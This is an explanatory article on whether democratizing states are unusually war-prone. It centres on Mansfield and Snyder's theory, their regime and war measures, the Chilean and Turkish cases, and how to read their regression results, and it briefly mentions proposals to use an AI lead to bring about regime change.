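# War-proneness of democratizing states and AI-assisted regime change

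## What counts as a democratizing state, and what counts as war?

Democratization is the movement of a state's institutions from autocracy toward government by free and competitive elections. A democratizing state is one that has recently moved in that direction, even if it never becomes a democracy. Since the mid-1990s, political scientists have argued over whether such states are unusually likely to go to war. Established democracies rarely if ever fight each other, but their record is no guide to how states behave while becoming democracies. In *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002), the political scientists Mansfield and Snyder placed the danger mainly in transitions that stop partway. Whether the evidence supports them depends a good deal on what counts as a transition and what counts as a war.

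The democratic peace is the pattern that two established democracies are very unlikely to fight each other, though either may well fight an autocracy. In an early count in 1964, Dean Babst examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments, according to *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research brief from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab. A third factor, such as trade, might produce both the democracy and the peace. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Imai and Lo calculated that such a factor would have to be 47 times more prevalent among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to account for the peace, which makes the link at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. The Stanford team regards this as the most compelling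 attempt so far to isolate the role of democracy itself. But the result covers only pairs in which both states are democratic, while the argument about democratizing states concerns a single country's wars with any opponent.

### Scoring regimes

Most statistical work on democratization and war relies on the Polity index, a yearly score for each state's institutions that runs from -10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Polity's coders look at how a country chooses its chief executive, how far other bodies can check that person, and how open and orderly political competition is. In the version that Mansfield and Snyder used, these judgments yield a democracy score and an autocracy score, each out of ten. The Polity score is the first minus the second, so a state with 5 for democracy and 4 for autocracy scores 1.

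Researchers have to divide this scale into categories to identify a transition. Mansfield and Snyder treat a state above 6 as a democracy, a state below -6 as an autocracy, and any state in between as a mixed regime, also called an anocracy. The Polity Project suggests slightly different lines, counting a score of exactly 6 as democracy and exactly -6 as autocracy. Mansfield and Snyder also tried cut-offs of ±5 and ±4 and report only modest differences in their results, but they concede that the lines are somewhat arbitrary. A small change in a single institution can move a state from -7 into the mixed category.

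The individual components of the Polity score also produce some odd classifications. Victorian Britain counts as a mixed regime if judged only by how openly it recruited its chief executive, because a hereditary monarch shared authority with a governing minister. The Soviet Union after Stalin counts as open on the same measure, so Mansfield and Snyder ran their tests with and without the communist countries, and got similar results. A state can also move toward democracy on the Polity scale without holding an election. Argentina shifted from autocracy to a mixed regime before the Falklands War of 1982 because of a freer press and newly legal parties, while elections were still only a prospect.

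A country's score can also drop below the threshold for democracy and then recover. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, scored the United States at 5 at the end of 2020 and at 8 for 2021. Anyone who compared only those two years would record a US transition to democracy. The center has since scored the country at 0 because it judges that the president has held unlimited executive authority since January 2025. These scores appear in notices on the center's website. The public dataset stops at 2018, and updates have been on hold since the US government ended its funding in February 2020.

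The main alternative is V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who rate over 600 attributes of political life, and covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. V-Dem combines these ratings into indices from 0 to 1. Its electoral index covers free and fair elections, the right to vote and organize, and freedom of expression. Its liberal index adds equal civil liberties and courts and legislatures that can restrain the executive. The choice of index can change how a country is classified. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, but they find the electoral side of its system stable for now.

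Unlike Polity, V-Dem has no separate category for mixed regimes. It sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. Of the 92 autocracies that Nord and colleagues counted at the end of 2025, 57 were electoral autocracies, including Russia, according to a summary by the analysis site Re: Russia. V-Dem classifies a state that Polity would place in the middle as either an autocracy or a democracy, so a researcher testing a claim about mixed regimes has to reconstruct that category from the underlying scores.

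V-Dem also uses "democratizing" differently from Mansfield and Snyder. Its researchers track substantial movement on a scale, and a country can move a long way without leaving its category. Nord and colleagues list 18 countries as democratizing in 2025 and 44 as moving the other way. Our World in Data describes a V-Dem dataset of 680 episodes of regime change, in either direction, between 1900 and 2019. Most of them ended before any transition took place or could not have produced one, as when a democracy became more democratic. Mansfield and Snyder's theory covers only states that cross from one type of regime to another.

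### Incomplete, complete, consolidated

An incomplete transition takes a state from autocracy to a mixed regime, while a complete transition takes it from either autocracy or a mixed regime to full democracy. Mansfield and Snyder decide whether a state is in transition in a given year by comparing its regime six years earlier with its regime one year earlier.

Norvania, an invented country, scores -8 through 1950. In 1951 its ruler legalizes opposition parties and accepts a weak parliament, and the score rises to 1. The score stays at 1 until 1961, when a fully competitive election and a parliament with real powers raise it to 8.

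| Year in which a war might begin | Score six years before | Score one year before | How Norvania counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–1956 | -8 | 1 | Incomplete transition |
| 1957–1961 | 1 | 1 | Stable mixed regime |
| 1962–1966 | 1 | 8 | Complete transition |
| 1967 onward | 8 | 8 | Stable democracy |

If Norvania goes to war in 1955, the war counts as evidence about incomplete transitions, but if it goes to war in 1959, with the same institutions and score, the war counts as evidence about stable mixed regimes. The claim about incomplete transitions is therefore about recent change. A country can stay halfway between autocracy and democracy for decades without being in transition.

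The five-year window is a compromise between shorter and longer spans. The politics that a transition sets off may take years to affect foreign policy, and records are often missing for the years right around a regime change. In earlier work, Mansfield and Snyder also used much longer spans and connected Britain's Reform Bill of 1832 with the Crimean War two decades later, but they came to think such spans were too imprecise for systematic tests. The one-year gap before the war makes researchers less likely to mistake an effect of the war for its cause, since going to war can itself change a regime, for instance by leading a government to centralize power.

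Norvania's democracy could reach 8 and still be insecure. A democracy is consolidated when its rules are safe enough that no major group expects to overturn them, which may happen long after a complete transition, or never. The Polity Project labels its top score "consolidated democracy", but a score describes how institutions operate in a given year, while consolidation depends on what soldiers, parties and voters expect of the future. Pakistan had the Polity score of a full democracy when it fought India at Kargil in 1999. Its army had a long history of taking power, and Mansfield and Snyder argue that the constant threat of another intervention kept its democracy from consolidating. They think the democratic peace begins only after consolidation. If so, a war between two elected governments, one of them new and insecure, is weak evidence against the democratic peace and a good example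 of the danger before consolidation.

### Which wars?

Most studies in this field use the Correlates of War project's list of wars since 1816. Under the rules in Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, fighting counts as a war if organized armed forces engage in sustained combat and at least 1,000 of their members die within twelve months, including those who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone. Civilian deaths do not count. The project sorts wars by who is fighting. In an interstate war, states fight each other. In an extra-state war, a state fights a non-state opponent beyond its borders, as in a colonial campaign. In a civil war, a government fights a group inside its own territory.

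Mansfield and Snyder study external war, which includes both interstate and extra-state wars. This choice follows from their argument, which is about politics inside the democratizing state and should hold whether or not the state's opponent is sovereign.

A state counts as a participant in an interstate war if it loses 100 soldiers or puts 1,000 into active combat, so a simple tally of participants gives a small contingent the same weight as the main army. A conflict can also move from one category to another. Sarkees gives the example of Vietnam, which the project lists as a civil war from 1960 and as an interstate war from 1965, when the United States began bombing the North. The project has since reclassified thirty older wars, including the Hungarian war of 1848 and the Tibetan war of 1956. It moved them from what it now calls the extra-state category to the category for wars within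 states, because the fighting took place inside a state's recognized territory. Mansfield and Snyder's war data end in 1992 and predate that revision, so some of what they count as external war would now count as internal. They report very similar results for interstate wars alone, which suggests that the reclassification does not explain their findings.

A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force between states, most often short of war. This is a much lower threshold than war, and a show of force at a border can meet it. Researchers like using disputes because there were over 2,400 between 1816 and 2014, while wars are so rare that a handful of cases can decide a result. But a study of disputes mostly covers confrontations that never became wars.

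Findings about disputes may not carry over to wars. Established democracies occasionally have disputes with one another, but these almost never become wars. According to Democracy Action Lab's summary, a 1989 study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found that, worldwide, periods with a larger share of democratic pairs had more conflicts overall but fewer wars. Whether the spread of democracy appears to have made the world more or less peaceful therefore depends on whether a researcher counts disputes or wars.

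Being in a war is also different from starting one. The Correlates of War project defines the initiator as the side whose forces first attacked in strength. Sarkees stresses that this is not a moral judgment, and that the initiator need not be the state that provoked the war or began the dispute behind it. For example, Mansfield and Snyder list Iran in 1980 as a state moving from autocracy to a mixed regime, but Iraq attacked it, so Iran counts as a transitional state at war but not as an initiator.

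Counts of the wars that democratizing states start and of the wars they take part in are both imperfect measures of whether democratization leads to war. A neighbor may attack a democratizing state because it fears the nationalism growing there, so the transition can help cause a war that the state did not start. A democratizing state may also attack out of opportunism unrelated to its change of regime. The choice of count affects the answer, since in Mansfield and Snyder's data the added risk of starting a war comes at a different time from the added risk of being in one.

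Civil war needs its own evidence, because a country could democratize without fighting any of its neighbors and still have a civil war. Mansfield and Snyder include civil war in their statistical model only as a background condition that might draw a state into fighting abroad, so their results cannot show whether a transition makes civil war more likely.

These definitions matter to a current policy debate. Some recent proposals would have democracies use an AI lead, an advantage in artificial intelligence large enough to bring economic or military superiority, to turn autocracies into democracies. Such a policy would deliberately create democratizing states, with no guarantee that their transitions would be complete.

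## Why would a half-finished transition lead to war?

A half-finished transition brings large numbers of people into politics before the country has institutions that can settle their disputes. In Mansfield and Snyder's account, politicians turn to nationalism to win these people's support, which then makes war hard to avoid. The argument does not depend on voters wanting to fight, and Mansfield and Snyder note in *Turbulent Transitions* (2007) that the public in a democratizing state often starts out strongly averse to war. In polls from early 1994, for example, Russians wanted their government to protect Russians living in neighboring states, but not by military intervention.

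### Why politicians turn to nationalism

Mansfield and Snyder start from a gap that the political scientist Samuel Huntington described in 1968, between high political participation and weak political institutions. A secure autocrat can suppress most demands, and an established democracy can sort through them with parties, courts and a legislature. A state that has only begun to democratize may be able to do neither. The old regime's controls have broken down, the new parties have few loyal supporters, and people distrust elections that the government may rig. Anyone who wants to govern has to build a coalition out of groups with incompatible demands.

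Mansfield and Snyder define nationalism as the doctrine that a people who see themselves as distinctive should rule themselves. It gives people a reason to follow new politicians who don't yet have a party organization or a record in office. During the French Revolution, for instance, the leaders of rival republican factions came to depend on talk of war and treason. The old regime's army officers, landowners and protected industries have another motive to promote nationalism, because they may lose their budgets and privileges once ordinary voters control the state. If they can convince voters that they are defending the nation and that their opponents are its enemies, they may keep popular support without giving voters real control.

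Snyder had developed this argument in *From Voting to Violence* (2000), which holds that much depends on whether a country's elite can accept democracy. According to Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, he contrasts Britain, where the rich could expect democracy to protect their property, with Germany, where landowners needed the state to shield them from industrial change. He expects a fairly harmless "civic" nationalism where elites can adapt and institutions are strong, and a more violent nationalism where either condition is missing.

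Voters also have to believe what they hear. In a mature democracy, journalists and opposition parties can rebut an invented foreign threat. Snyder argues that a partial monopoly of the press may be worse than total state control, because people discount official propaganda but trust a press that appears competitive. The owner of half the country's newspapers may also own every newspaper a particular group reads. In Weimar Germany, most smaller cities and towns got their news from a single wire service, whose owner was a former director of the steelmaker Krupp and the head of the largest nationalist party. Mansfield and Snyder note that the wire service's readers later became a central part of Hitler's electorate.

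### Four routes to war

Nationalist politics does not have to end in war, so the theory also has to explain how it can. Mansfield and Snyder describe several routes, and Germany before 1914 is their main example for most of them. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck granted universal suffrage in the new German Empire after 1870 because he expected the peasants to vote conservative. The kaiser still appointed the ministers, and the elected Reichstag had little say over foreign and military affairs. Industrialization then produced a large working class and an ambitious middle class. Neither could get what it wanted through the Reichstag, so many people joined pressure groups instead.

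One cause is logrolling, in which interest groups trade support, each backing the others on whatever they care about most. In the German "marriage of iron and rye", aristocratic landowners backed the battle fleet that industry wanted, and industry backed high tariffs on farm products. Catholic deputies voted for the naval budget in return for the repeal of anti-Catholic laws. The burden fell on taxpayers, consumers and conscripts, who could have voted the coalition out in a working democracy. Together, these bargains produced a foreign policy that antagonized several powers at once, though no group had to want that result. Germany planned both a big army and a costly navy, but no group was willing to pay for them.

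Nationalist outbidding is a competition between politicians to appear the firmest defender of the nation. To gain support, the German government told the public that enemies encircled the country. Middle-class groups such as the Navy League argued that, if this was true, the government's feeble policies were putting Germany in danger and more vigorous people should take over. To win back its nationalist credentials, the government provoked confrontations with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. It could no longer back down without seeming to betray its own claims, and when it settled the 1911 crisis by compromise, the nationalist lobbies accused it of selling out. The crises also pushed France, Russia and Britain closer together, which made the encirclement more real and, in Mansfield and Snyder's reading, moved German leaders toward a preventive war in 1914.

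A leader who expects to lose power may also gamble on success abroad, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a president has a 10 percent chance of staying in office if he keeps the peace and a 30 percent chance if he picks a fight with a neighbor. If he cares mainly about his job, the fight is a good bet for him even if it is a terrible one for the country. It also helps him that he knows more about the odds than the public does. Before France went to war with Austria in 1859, Napoleon III told his ministers that the war would alarm people at first, but that national feeling would then reunite parties that were drifting apart. Johannes Miquel, who revived the iron and rye coalition around 1900, likewise told colleagues that successes abroad would be well received in the Reichstag and soften political divisions.

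A divided government can also cause war by sending contradictory signals. To settle a dispute peacefully, each side has to believe the other's threats and promises. This is difficult if one faction offers a compromise while another prepares to attack, or if the minister making a promise may be out of office within weeks. In July 1914 Austrian leaders received conflicting advice from the German chancellor, Bethmann, and the chief of staff, Moltke, and asked which of them ruled in Berlin. Japan's government had a worse problem in 1931, when its army in Manchuria started a war without informing Tokyo. Other states have little reason to trust assurances from a government like that, even if the ministers who give them are sincere.

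Germany is an imperfect example because Bismarck had introduced universal suffrage some four decades before 1914, and the statistical version of the theory counts only changes within the previous five years or so. Logrolling and outbidding require mass politics, weak accountability and an elite with something to lose. A mixed regime can have all of these for a long time, so the mechanisms do not obviously require a recent transition. The German case makes them plausible, but it does little to show that the danger is greatest just after a transition.

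### Chile, 1879

Chile fits the timing better. In 1874 it extended the vote to all men who owned property. Parties began to compete for a larger electorate, and the government had to defend its policies in public and pay more attention to Congress. In the data that Mansfield and Snyder use, these changes moved Chile from autocracy to a mixed regime. Its institutions were weak. It scored 3 on the 0-to-10 index of domestic concentration, which measures how far authority is regulated and held by the central government, compared with an average of 5.6 in their sample.

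Five years later, a severe slump sent unemployed workers into the capital, Santiago, just as Chile was quarreling with Argentina over the Straits of Magellan. Mobs protested against the Argentine negotiator's public statements, and members of the opposition Conservative Party called President Aníbal Pinto's foreign policy cowardly. Bolivia's government concluded that Chile was too busy with Argentina to resist and sharply raised taxes on Chilean companies mining nitrates in the Bolivian-owned Atacama Desert. The nitrate companies planted pro-war stories in the Chilean press. Congressional elections were due that year, and the opposition parties needed an issue to use against Pinto.

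Pinto had hoped to avoid war with Bolivia and its ally Peru, as he had with Argentina. But the historian William Sater, whom Mansfield and Snyder quote, judged that Pinto had to declare war if he wanted to remain president. This began the War of the Pacific. It is a clear case of outbidding. An economic interest group added to the pressure, and the people pushing for war did not have to make the decision. But Chile also had a concrete grievance, because Bolivia had raised taxes on Chilean companies, and valuable nitrate deposits were at stake. A Chilean autocrat might have fought over them too, a possibility Mansfield and Snyder do not discuss.

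### Turkey, 1974

Mansfield and Snyder discuss Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in the summer of 1974. Turkey had restored elections in 1973, two years after the military took power, and the Polity data they use count this as a complete transition, not a half-finished one. They include Turkey because they also expect some danger just after a complete transition, especially where the army may step in again. Turkey's domestic concentration score was 4.

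The 1973 elections produced an unlikely coalition between the social democrats of Bülent Ecevit, who became prime minister, and the Islamists of Necmettin Erbakan. They agreed on little except a hard line on Cyprus and a wish to stand up to American pressure over it. Ecevit's party saw the Greeks as pawns of American capitalism, while Erbakan's saw them as representatives of Christendom. The army distrusted both parties. The coalition was also fragile. *Minority Government Turkish Coalition Still Survives All Opposition*, a newspaper article from that October, reported that some twenty of Erbakan's deputies had rebelled over an amnesty bill that May and that Ecevit had almost resigned.

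Cyprus had a Greek majority and a Turkish minority. Under treaties of 1960, Turkey, Greece and Britain guaranteed its independence, and each could act alone to restore it if joint action failed. On July 15, 1974, supporters of union with Greece, backed by the military junta in Athens, overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkish troops landed five days later. In Mansfield and Snyder's account, Ecevit and Erbakan each knew that restraint would give power to the other or to the army, while the newly free press, often allied with the parties, was full of nationalist sentiment.

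They also think both men had learned from an earlier prime minister, Süleyman Demirel. He backed away from invading Cyprus in 1967 under American pressure and, they write, lost power largely as a result. Meyer (2000), in *Policy Watershed*, agrees that the episode hurt Demirel. His threats got Greek troops withdrawn from the island, yet every opposition party attacked him for missing the chance to invade. But Demirel stayed in office until the military intervened in 1971, more than three years later, so Cyprus was probably not the main reason for his fall.

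Mansfield and Snyder concede that Turkey might have invaded under a different type of regime, but add that such a regime might instead have found a diplomatic solution or even prevented the coup in Cyprus. Özkan (2018), in *Organizational Response to Recurring Foreign Policy Crises*, gives reasons to take the concession seriously. He compares 1974 with the crises of 1964 and 1967, when the Turkish parliament also authorized force but the government held back. The army favored intervention all three times, and Turkey had a coalition government in both 1964 and 1974, so domestic pressure for war was not new.

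Özkan finds that other changes since the 1960s explain the invasion better than bargaining inside the government does. Turkish leaders thought union with Greece unlikely in the 1960s, but after the coup of 1974 they believed it was close, and Ecevit warned that Greek bombers based on Cyprus could reach central Turkey. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson had told Turkey that its allies might not defend it if an invasion drew in the Soviet Union. By 1974 the superpowers were on better terms, and neither made a serious effort to stop the landing. By then Turkey's army, which had prepared mainly for a war against the Soviet Union, also had the equipment and plans for an operation in Cyprus.

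Domestic politics may explain more of what Turkey did next. Turkey agreed to a ceasefire on July 22, and within a day both the Greek junta and the new regime in Cyprus had collapsed. A return to the old constitution seemed possible, but Turkey demanded largely self-governing Greek and Turkish areas in Cyprus. It attacked again on August 14, took 37 percent of the island and drove about 180,000 Greek Cypriots from their homes. Meyer thinks the huge public acclaim for Ecevit after the first landing was quite possibly a significant factor in the second attack. Turkey's foreign minister said that delay would endanger the exposed troops already on the island. But the threat that Özkan emphasizes had receded by August, and the political rewards of going further had become obvious. Even Demirel moved toward nationalism after the operation, according to *The Justice Party's Cyprus Policy and Its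 Impact on Turkish Foreign Policy* (2025).

Greece's part in the crisis is the best example of gambling for resurrection. By 1973 some members of the junta wanted a constitutional republic. The hard-liners pressed for union with Cyprus, arguing that such an urgent national cause justified keeping the military in power. The gamble failed, and the junta fell. Mansfield and Snyder describe the conflict as partly a product of the expectation that democracy would return. This reading is reasonable but stretches the theory, because Greece was still a dictatorship and its rulers were trying to prevent a transition.

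### How this differs from a diversionary war

Mansfield and Snyder accept that their argument overlaps with the diversionary theory of war, the idea that governments in trouble start wars to distract their citizens. A psychological version of the theory holds that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united. Research suggests that this happens only if the group is already fairly cohesive, if the threat seems to endanger everyone, and if people blame the outsiders for it rather than their own leaders. A country in the middle of a transition may meet none of these conditions, but Mansfield and Snyder argue that nationalist ideology can create them by giving people a shared identity and a ready explanation of who is to blame.

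In another version, an embattled leader calculates that success abroad will prove his competence. Mansfield and Snyder doubt that this explains the wars of democratizing states, because these states are not especially good at choosing wars they can win easily and with few losses. They find it more plausible that leaders gamble on war out of desperation, and their theory is meant to identify when leaders will have both the motive to gamble and enough influence over the media to win public support for it.

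The larger difference is that a diversionary war is a leader's choice, while in Mansfield and Snyder's theory, rivals and interest groups can push a leader into a war he would rather avoid, as they did Pinto. Mansfield and Snyder therefore expect wars to cluster after incomplete transitions in states with weak institutions. If diversion alone explained war, wars should follow recessions and scandals in every type of regime, since any leader could choose to start one.

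### Rival explanations

Other explanations for a link between transitions and war do not depend on nationalism. The most useful difference between them is who they predict will attack first.

| Explanation | Where the risk of external war should be higher | Who should attack first |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist competition (Mansfield and Snyder) | In states partway from autocracy to democracy, above all those with weak institutions | Often the democratizing state, after some delay |
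| Weakness invites attack | In any state that a transition has left weak | A neighbor, soon after the transition |
| Any regime change is destabilizing | In states moving toward democracy or toward autocracy | No clear prediction |
| Weak states cannot fight abroad | Not in democratizing states with weak institutions, which should fight fewer such wars | Rarely the democratizing state |

If neighbors attack because a democratizing state is weak, they should strike early, before the new government has reorganized its army. Nationalist politicians need time to build coalitions and spread their message, so wars that democratizing states start should tend to come later. Mansfield and Snyder report that these states do start wars unusually often, which counts against the idea that they are mainly victims. Still, some were responding to their opponents' actions, as Turkey did to a coup that Athens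 had backed and Chile did to Bolivia's new taxes. Both explanations can also apply to the same war, if a neighbor that fears a revolutionary state strikes while it is still weak. The political scientist Stephen Walt interprets the attacks on Bolshevik Russia and on Iran in 1980 this way.

The idea that any regime change is destabilizing is easier to test, because it implies that a move toward autocracy is as dangerous as a move toward democracy. Mansfield and Snyder expect moves toward autocracy to be less dangerous, because a ruler who is shutting people out of politics gains less from popular nationalism and has fewer competitors to outbid. This reasoning is strongest for outbidding. It is weaker for gambling and mixed signals, since a new dictator can also gamble out of fear of losing power, and a divided junta, like the Greek one, can also send mixed signals.

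The most direct challenge to Mansfield and Snyder is the claim that weak states cannot fight abroad, because weak institutions are the central condition that they say makes war more likely. A government that cannot manage its own politics may also struggle to collect taxes or supply an army beyond its borders, and any violence may stay at home. Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, report that very few incomplete democratizers with weak institutions have taken part in external wars.

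A half-finished transition can lead to war partly because a state with weak political institutions may still have a strong army. The domestic concentration index reflects how a state chooses and constrains its rulers and how much power local governments have, not military strength. Turkey scored 4 on the index but could still land troops by sea and air on the same morning. In Germany, Japan and Turkey, the army was among the strongest organizations in the country, which was one reason civilian politicians had trouble controlling it. The theory seems to require both a political system too weak to restrain nationalist competition and an army strong enough to act on it. A country whose army has collapsed along with the old regime would be much less likely to go to war abroad.

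## What did Mansfield and Snyder find?

Mansfield and Snyder first claimed that democratizing states in general are more likely to go to war. By 2002 they had narrowed the claim to states that stop partway to democracy and have weak institutions. In their main model, such a state's risk of entering an external war is as high as 11.3 percent a year, compared with about 2.4 percent for a state with no recent regime change. The added risk shrinks quickly as institutions get stronger and disappears in a state with average institutions.

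### The broad claim of 1995

In *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995), Mansfield and Snyder counted a state as democratizing after a complete or incomplete transition. According to *Mansfield and Snyder* (2008), a blogger's summary of the article, they found that such states were more likely to fight wars than states whose regimes had not changed. They also argued that democratizing states do fight democracies.

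Accounts differ on how large the difference was. Patrick Appel's post *Nations In Transition*, on Andrew Sullivan's blog, quotes a reader who cited Mansfield and Snyder's *Foreign Affairs* article, *Democratization and War* (1995), and thought that new democracies were ten times as likely as stable autocracies to go to war in their first ten years. A second reader wrote that the article's main graph shows a difference of about 60 percent, and that the result is much weaker for larger interstate wars. A 60 percent increase would raise a yearly risk of 2 percent to 3.2 percent, while a tenfold increase would raise it to 20 percent. The lower figure is only one person's reading of a graph, but it suggests a much more modest finding than the one people often quote.

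Mansfield and Snyder later conceded that their early studies had left out several important causes of war. For instance, great powers fight more wars than other states, and several of the democratizing states that went to war were great powers. The early studies also did not fully explain which transitions are dangerous. An undated essay from the Hoover Institution gives two conditions that make war more likely: a much weakened central government, and a transition that stalls between autocracy and democracy. These conditions became the core of the 2002 study.

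By then other researchers had challenged the claim. Mansfield and Snyder replied that many of these tests covered different events from their own. Some counted any shift toward democracy, even within a single type of regime, and others only a jump from autocracy all the way to democracy. The reply is fair, but it made the claim more specific after the first results were in, and Mansfield and Snyder tested the new version on largely the same historical record.

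### The design of the 2002 study

The 2002 study covers every state that the Correlates of War project lists as a member of the international system between 1816 and 1992. Its main model uses 9,229 observations, each covering one state in one year. The model relates whether the state entered an external war that year to any regime change in the preceding five years.

Mansfield and Snyder distinguish four kinds of transition: incomplete transitions toward democracy, complete transitions to democracy, shifts from democracy to a mixed regime, and shifts from either a democracy or a mixed regime to full autocracy. States whose regime did not change are the baseline. The wars that followed incomplete transitions include those of Prussia under Bismarck, Serbia's Balkan Wars, and Pakistan's wars with India in 1965 and 1971.

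The model also takes account of other influences on war:

- **Major powers.** Mansfield and Snyder find that major powers are three to four times as likely as other states to enter a war.
- **Civil war.** A civil war the year before never has a statistically significant effect.
- **Time since the last war.** States that have fought recently may differ from states that have been at peace for decades, so the model includes a flexible curve for the number of years since a state last entered a war.
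- **The balance among the major powers.** Wars are more likely to begin when power is evenly spread. Going from the least even distribution on record to the most even raises the risk about as much as being a major power does.

Mansfield and Snyder measure that balance as the square root of (ΣS² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of major powers and S is each one's share of their combined resources, including population, industry and military spending. The result is 0 if all the powers have equal shares and 1 if a single power has everything. They include it partly because a world dominated by a few democracies might produce both more democratization and a different amount of war.

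The last measure is the domestic concentration score, which Mansfield and Snyder use as a proxy for strong institutions. The score is higher if the executive faces few constraints and local governments have little independent power, and a powerful legislature or a federal system lowers it. So "weak institutions" in this study partly means dispersed power, which isn't always a weakness.

### Reading the regression

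Mansfield and Snyder use an interaction term to test whether an incomplete transition is more dangerous where institutions are weak. Suppose a farmer wants to know how much fertilizer adds to a crop. Fertilizer may help a lot in wet years and hardly at all in dry ones, but a simple model estimates a single effect for all years. If the farmer adds a term that multiplies fertilizer by rainfall, the estimated effect can vary with the rain. Mansfield and Snyder likewise multiply incomplete transition (1 if a state has had one, 0 if not) by the state's domestic concentration score.

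They used logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 2.4 percent, for example, equals odds of about 1 to 41. The model adds up each factor's effect on the natural logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 100 percent.

In the main model, which uses the overall Polity score, the coefficient for an incomplete transition is 2.683 and the coefficient for the interaction is -0.515. For a state with a concentration score of C, an incomplete transition therefore changes the log of the odds by:

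2.683 − (0.515 × C)

If C is 2, the result is 1.653. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives 5.2, so the transition makes the odds of war 5.2 times as high. If C is 4, the transition makes the odds 1.9 times as high.

The 2002 article does not give the risk for a state with no transition, but readers can calculate it from the published figures. Dividing the odds after an incomplete transition by the multiplier gives a baseline of about 2.4 percent a year at every level of concentration. The baseline barely varies because concentration, whose coefficient is 0.005, has almost no effect by itself.

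| Domestic concentration | Effect of an incomplete transition on the odds of war | Yearly risk after an incomplete transition | Yearly risk after a complete transition | Yearly risk after a move from democracy to a mixed regime | Yearly risk after a move to full autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 5.2 | 11.3% | 2.9% | – | – |
| 3 | × 3.1 | 7.1% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 4 | × 1.9 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 3.2% | – |
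| 5 | × 1.1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | – |
| 6 | × 0.7 | 1.6% | 1.8% | – | 1.6% |
| 7 | × 0.4 | 1.0% | – | – | 1.9% |

These risks are for a state that is not a major power and has no civil war, and they assume an average distribution of power among the major powers. Some cells are empty because Mansfield and Snyder give a risk only within the range of scores at which wars began after that kind of transition.

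If a yearly risk of 11.3 percent stayed the same for five years, the chance of at least one war would be about 45 percent, compared with about 11 percent at the baseline risk. For a major power, the coefficients imply a yearly risk of about 8 percent without a transition and 32 percent after an incomplete one at a concentration of 2. The 32 percent figure depends on the model's assumption that a transition multiplies the odds of war by the same factor for a major power as for any other state.

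The added risk reaches zero where 0.515 × C equals 2.683, at a concentration score of about 5.2. At the sample average of 5.6, the model implies a yearly risk of about 2.0 percent after an incomplete transition, slightly below the baseline. The safer conclusion is that the danger is confined to states with below-average scores, not that incomplete transitions make well-organized states more peaceful. The model fits a straight line to the log of the odds, and a line steep enough to capture a large danger at low scores will tend to fall below zero at high ones.

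The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is 1.343 for the transition coefficient and 0.259 for the interaction. Each coefficient is about twice its standard error, which only just passes the usual test of significance. The published risks have no margins of error, so 11.3 percent looks more exact than it is. Narang and Nelson later argued that the claim about weak states rests on very few wars, a criticism that applies to the top rows of the table.

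### Do other transitions carry the same risk?

After a complete transition, the predicted risk stays close to the baseline at every level of concentration, and neither relevant coefficient is statistically significant. The same is true of moves to full autocracy. This supports the idea that transitions are dangerous when they stop partway.

The main model cannot show that moving to a mixed regime from autocracy is more dangerous than moving to one from democracy. The coefficients for moves from democracy are 2.146 and -0.460, close to the 2.683 and -0.515 for moves from autocracy (incomplete democratization). The 2.146 is not statistically significant, but it differs from 2.683 by much less than the standard error of either estimate.

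Mansfield and Snyder have two better arguments for a difference between incomplete democratization and a move from democracy to a mixed regime. First, no state that had moved from democracy to a mixed regime went to war with a concentration score below 4, and all the wars after such moves began during the years of the two world wars or the Korean War. Second, the difference is much clearer when they measure regime change only by the competitiveness of political participation. The coefficients for a move from democracy to a mixed regime are then close to zero, while those for incomplete democratization hardly change.

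### Where "eight to ten times" comes from

Even at a concentration of 2, the risk of war in the main model is 11.3 percent, a little under five times the baseline. This does not support the common claim that democratizing states with weak institutions are eight to ten times as likely to go to war. Larger multiples come from other measures of regime change. Mansfield and Snyder reran the model with each of three components of the Polity score, and then with a count of how many of the three had changed.

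| Measure of regime change | Transition coefficient | Interaction coefficient | Effect on the odds of war at a concentration of 3 | Concentration at which the added risk reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Polity score | 2.683 | -0.515 | × 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Competitiveness of political participation | 2.639 | -0.571 | × 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Openness of executive recruitment | 5.388 | -1.109 | × 7.9 | 4.9 |
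| Constraints on the chief executive | 2.384 | -0.389 | × 3.4 | 6.1 |
| All three components changing at once | 1.772 per component | -0.340 per component | × 9.5 | 5.2 |

The two largest multipliers, 7.9 and 9.5, are close to the popular figure. They apply to odds, so they somewhat exaggerate the difference in risk. Multiplying the odds by 7.9 raises the baseline risk of 2.4 percent to about 16 percent, which is between six and seven times as high.

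The measure of executive recruitment gives even larger numbers for weaker states. At a concentration of 2, it implies odds about 24 times as high, or a yearly risk of roughly 37 percent from the same baseline. In Mansfield and Snyder's 2007 chapter, the scale of the chart for this measure goes up to 40 percent, while those for the other measures stop at 16 or 18 percent. But this is also the measure that misclassifies Victorian Britain and the post-Stalin Soviet Union. The competitiveness of participation, which Mansfield and Snyder consider especially important for judging their theory, gives the smallest multiplier in the table.

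The main model also gives a factor of about eleven between the risk at a concentration of 2 (11.3 percent) and the risk at 7 (1.0 percent). Both states in that comparison have had an incomplete transition, so the factor measures the importance of institutions, not the effect of democratizing.

### How well does the result survive other tests?

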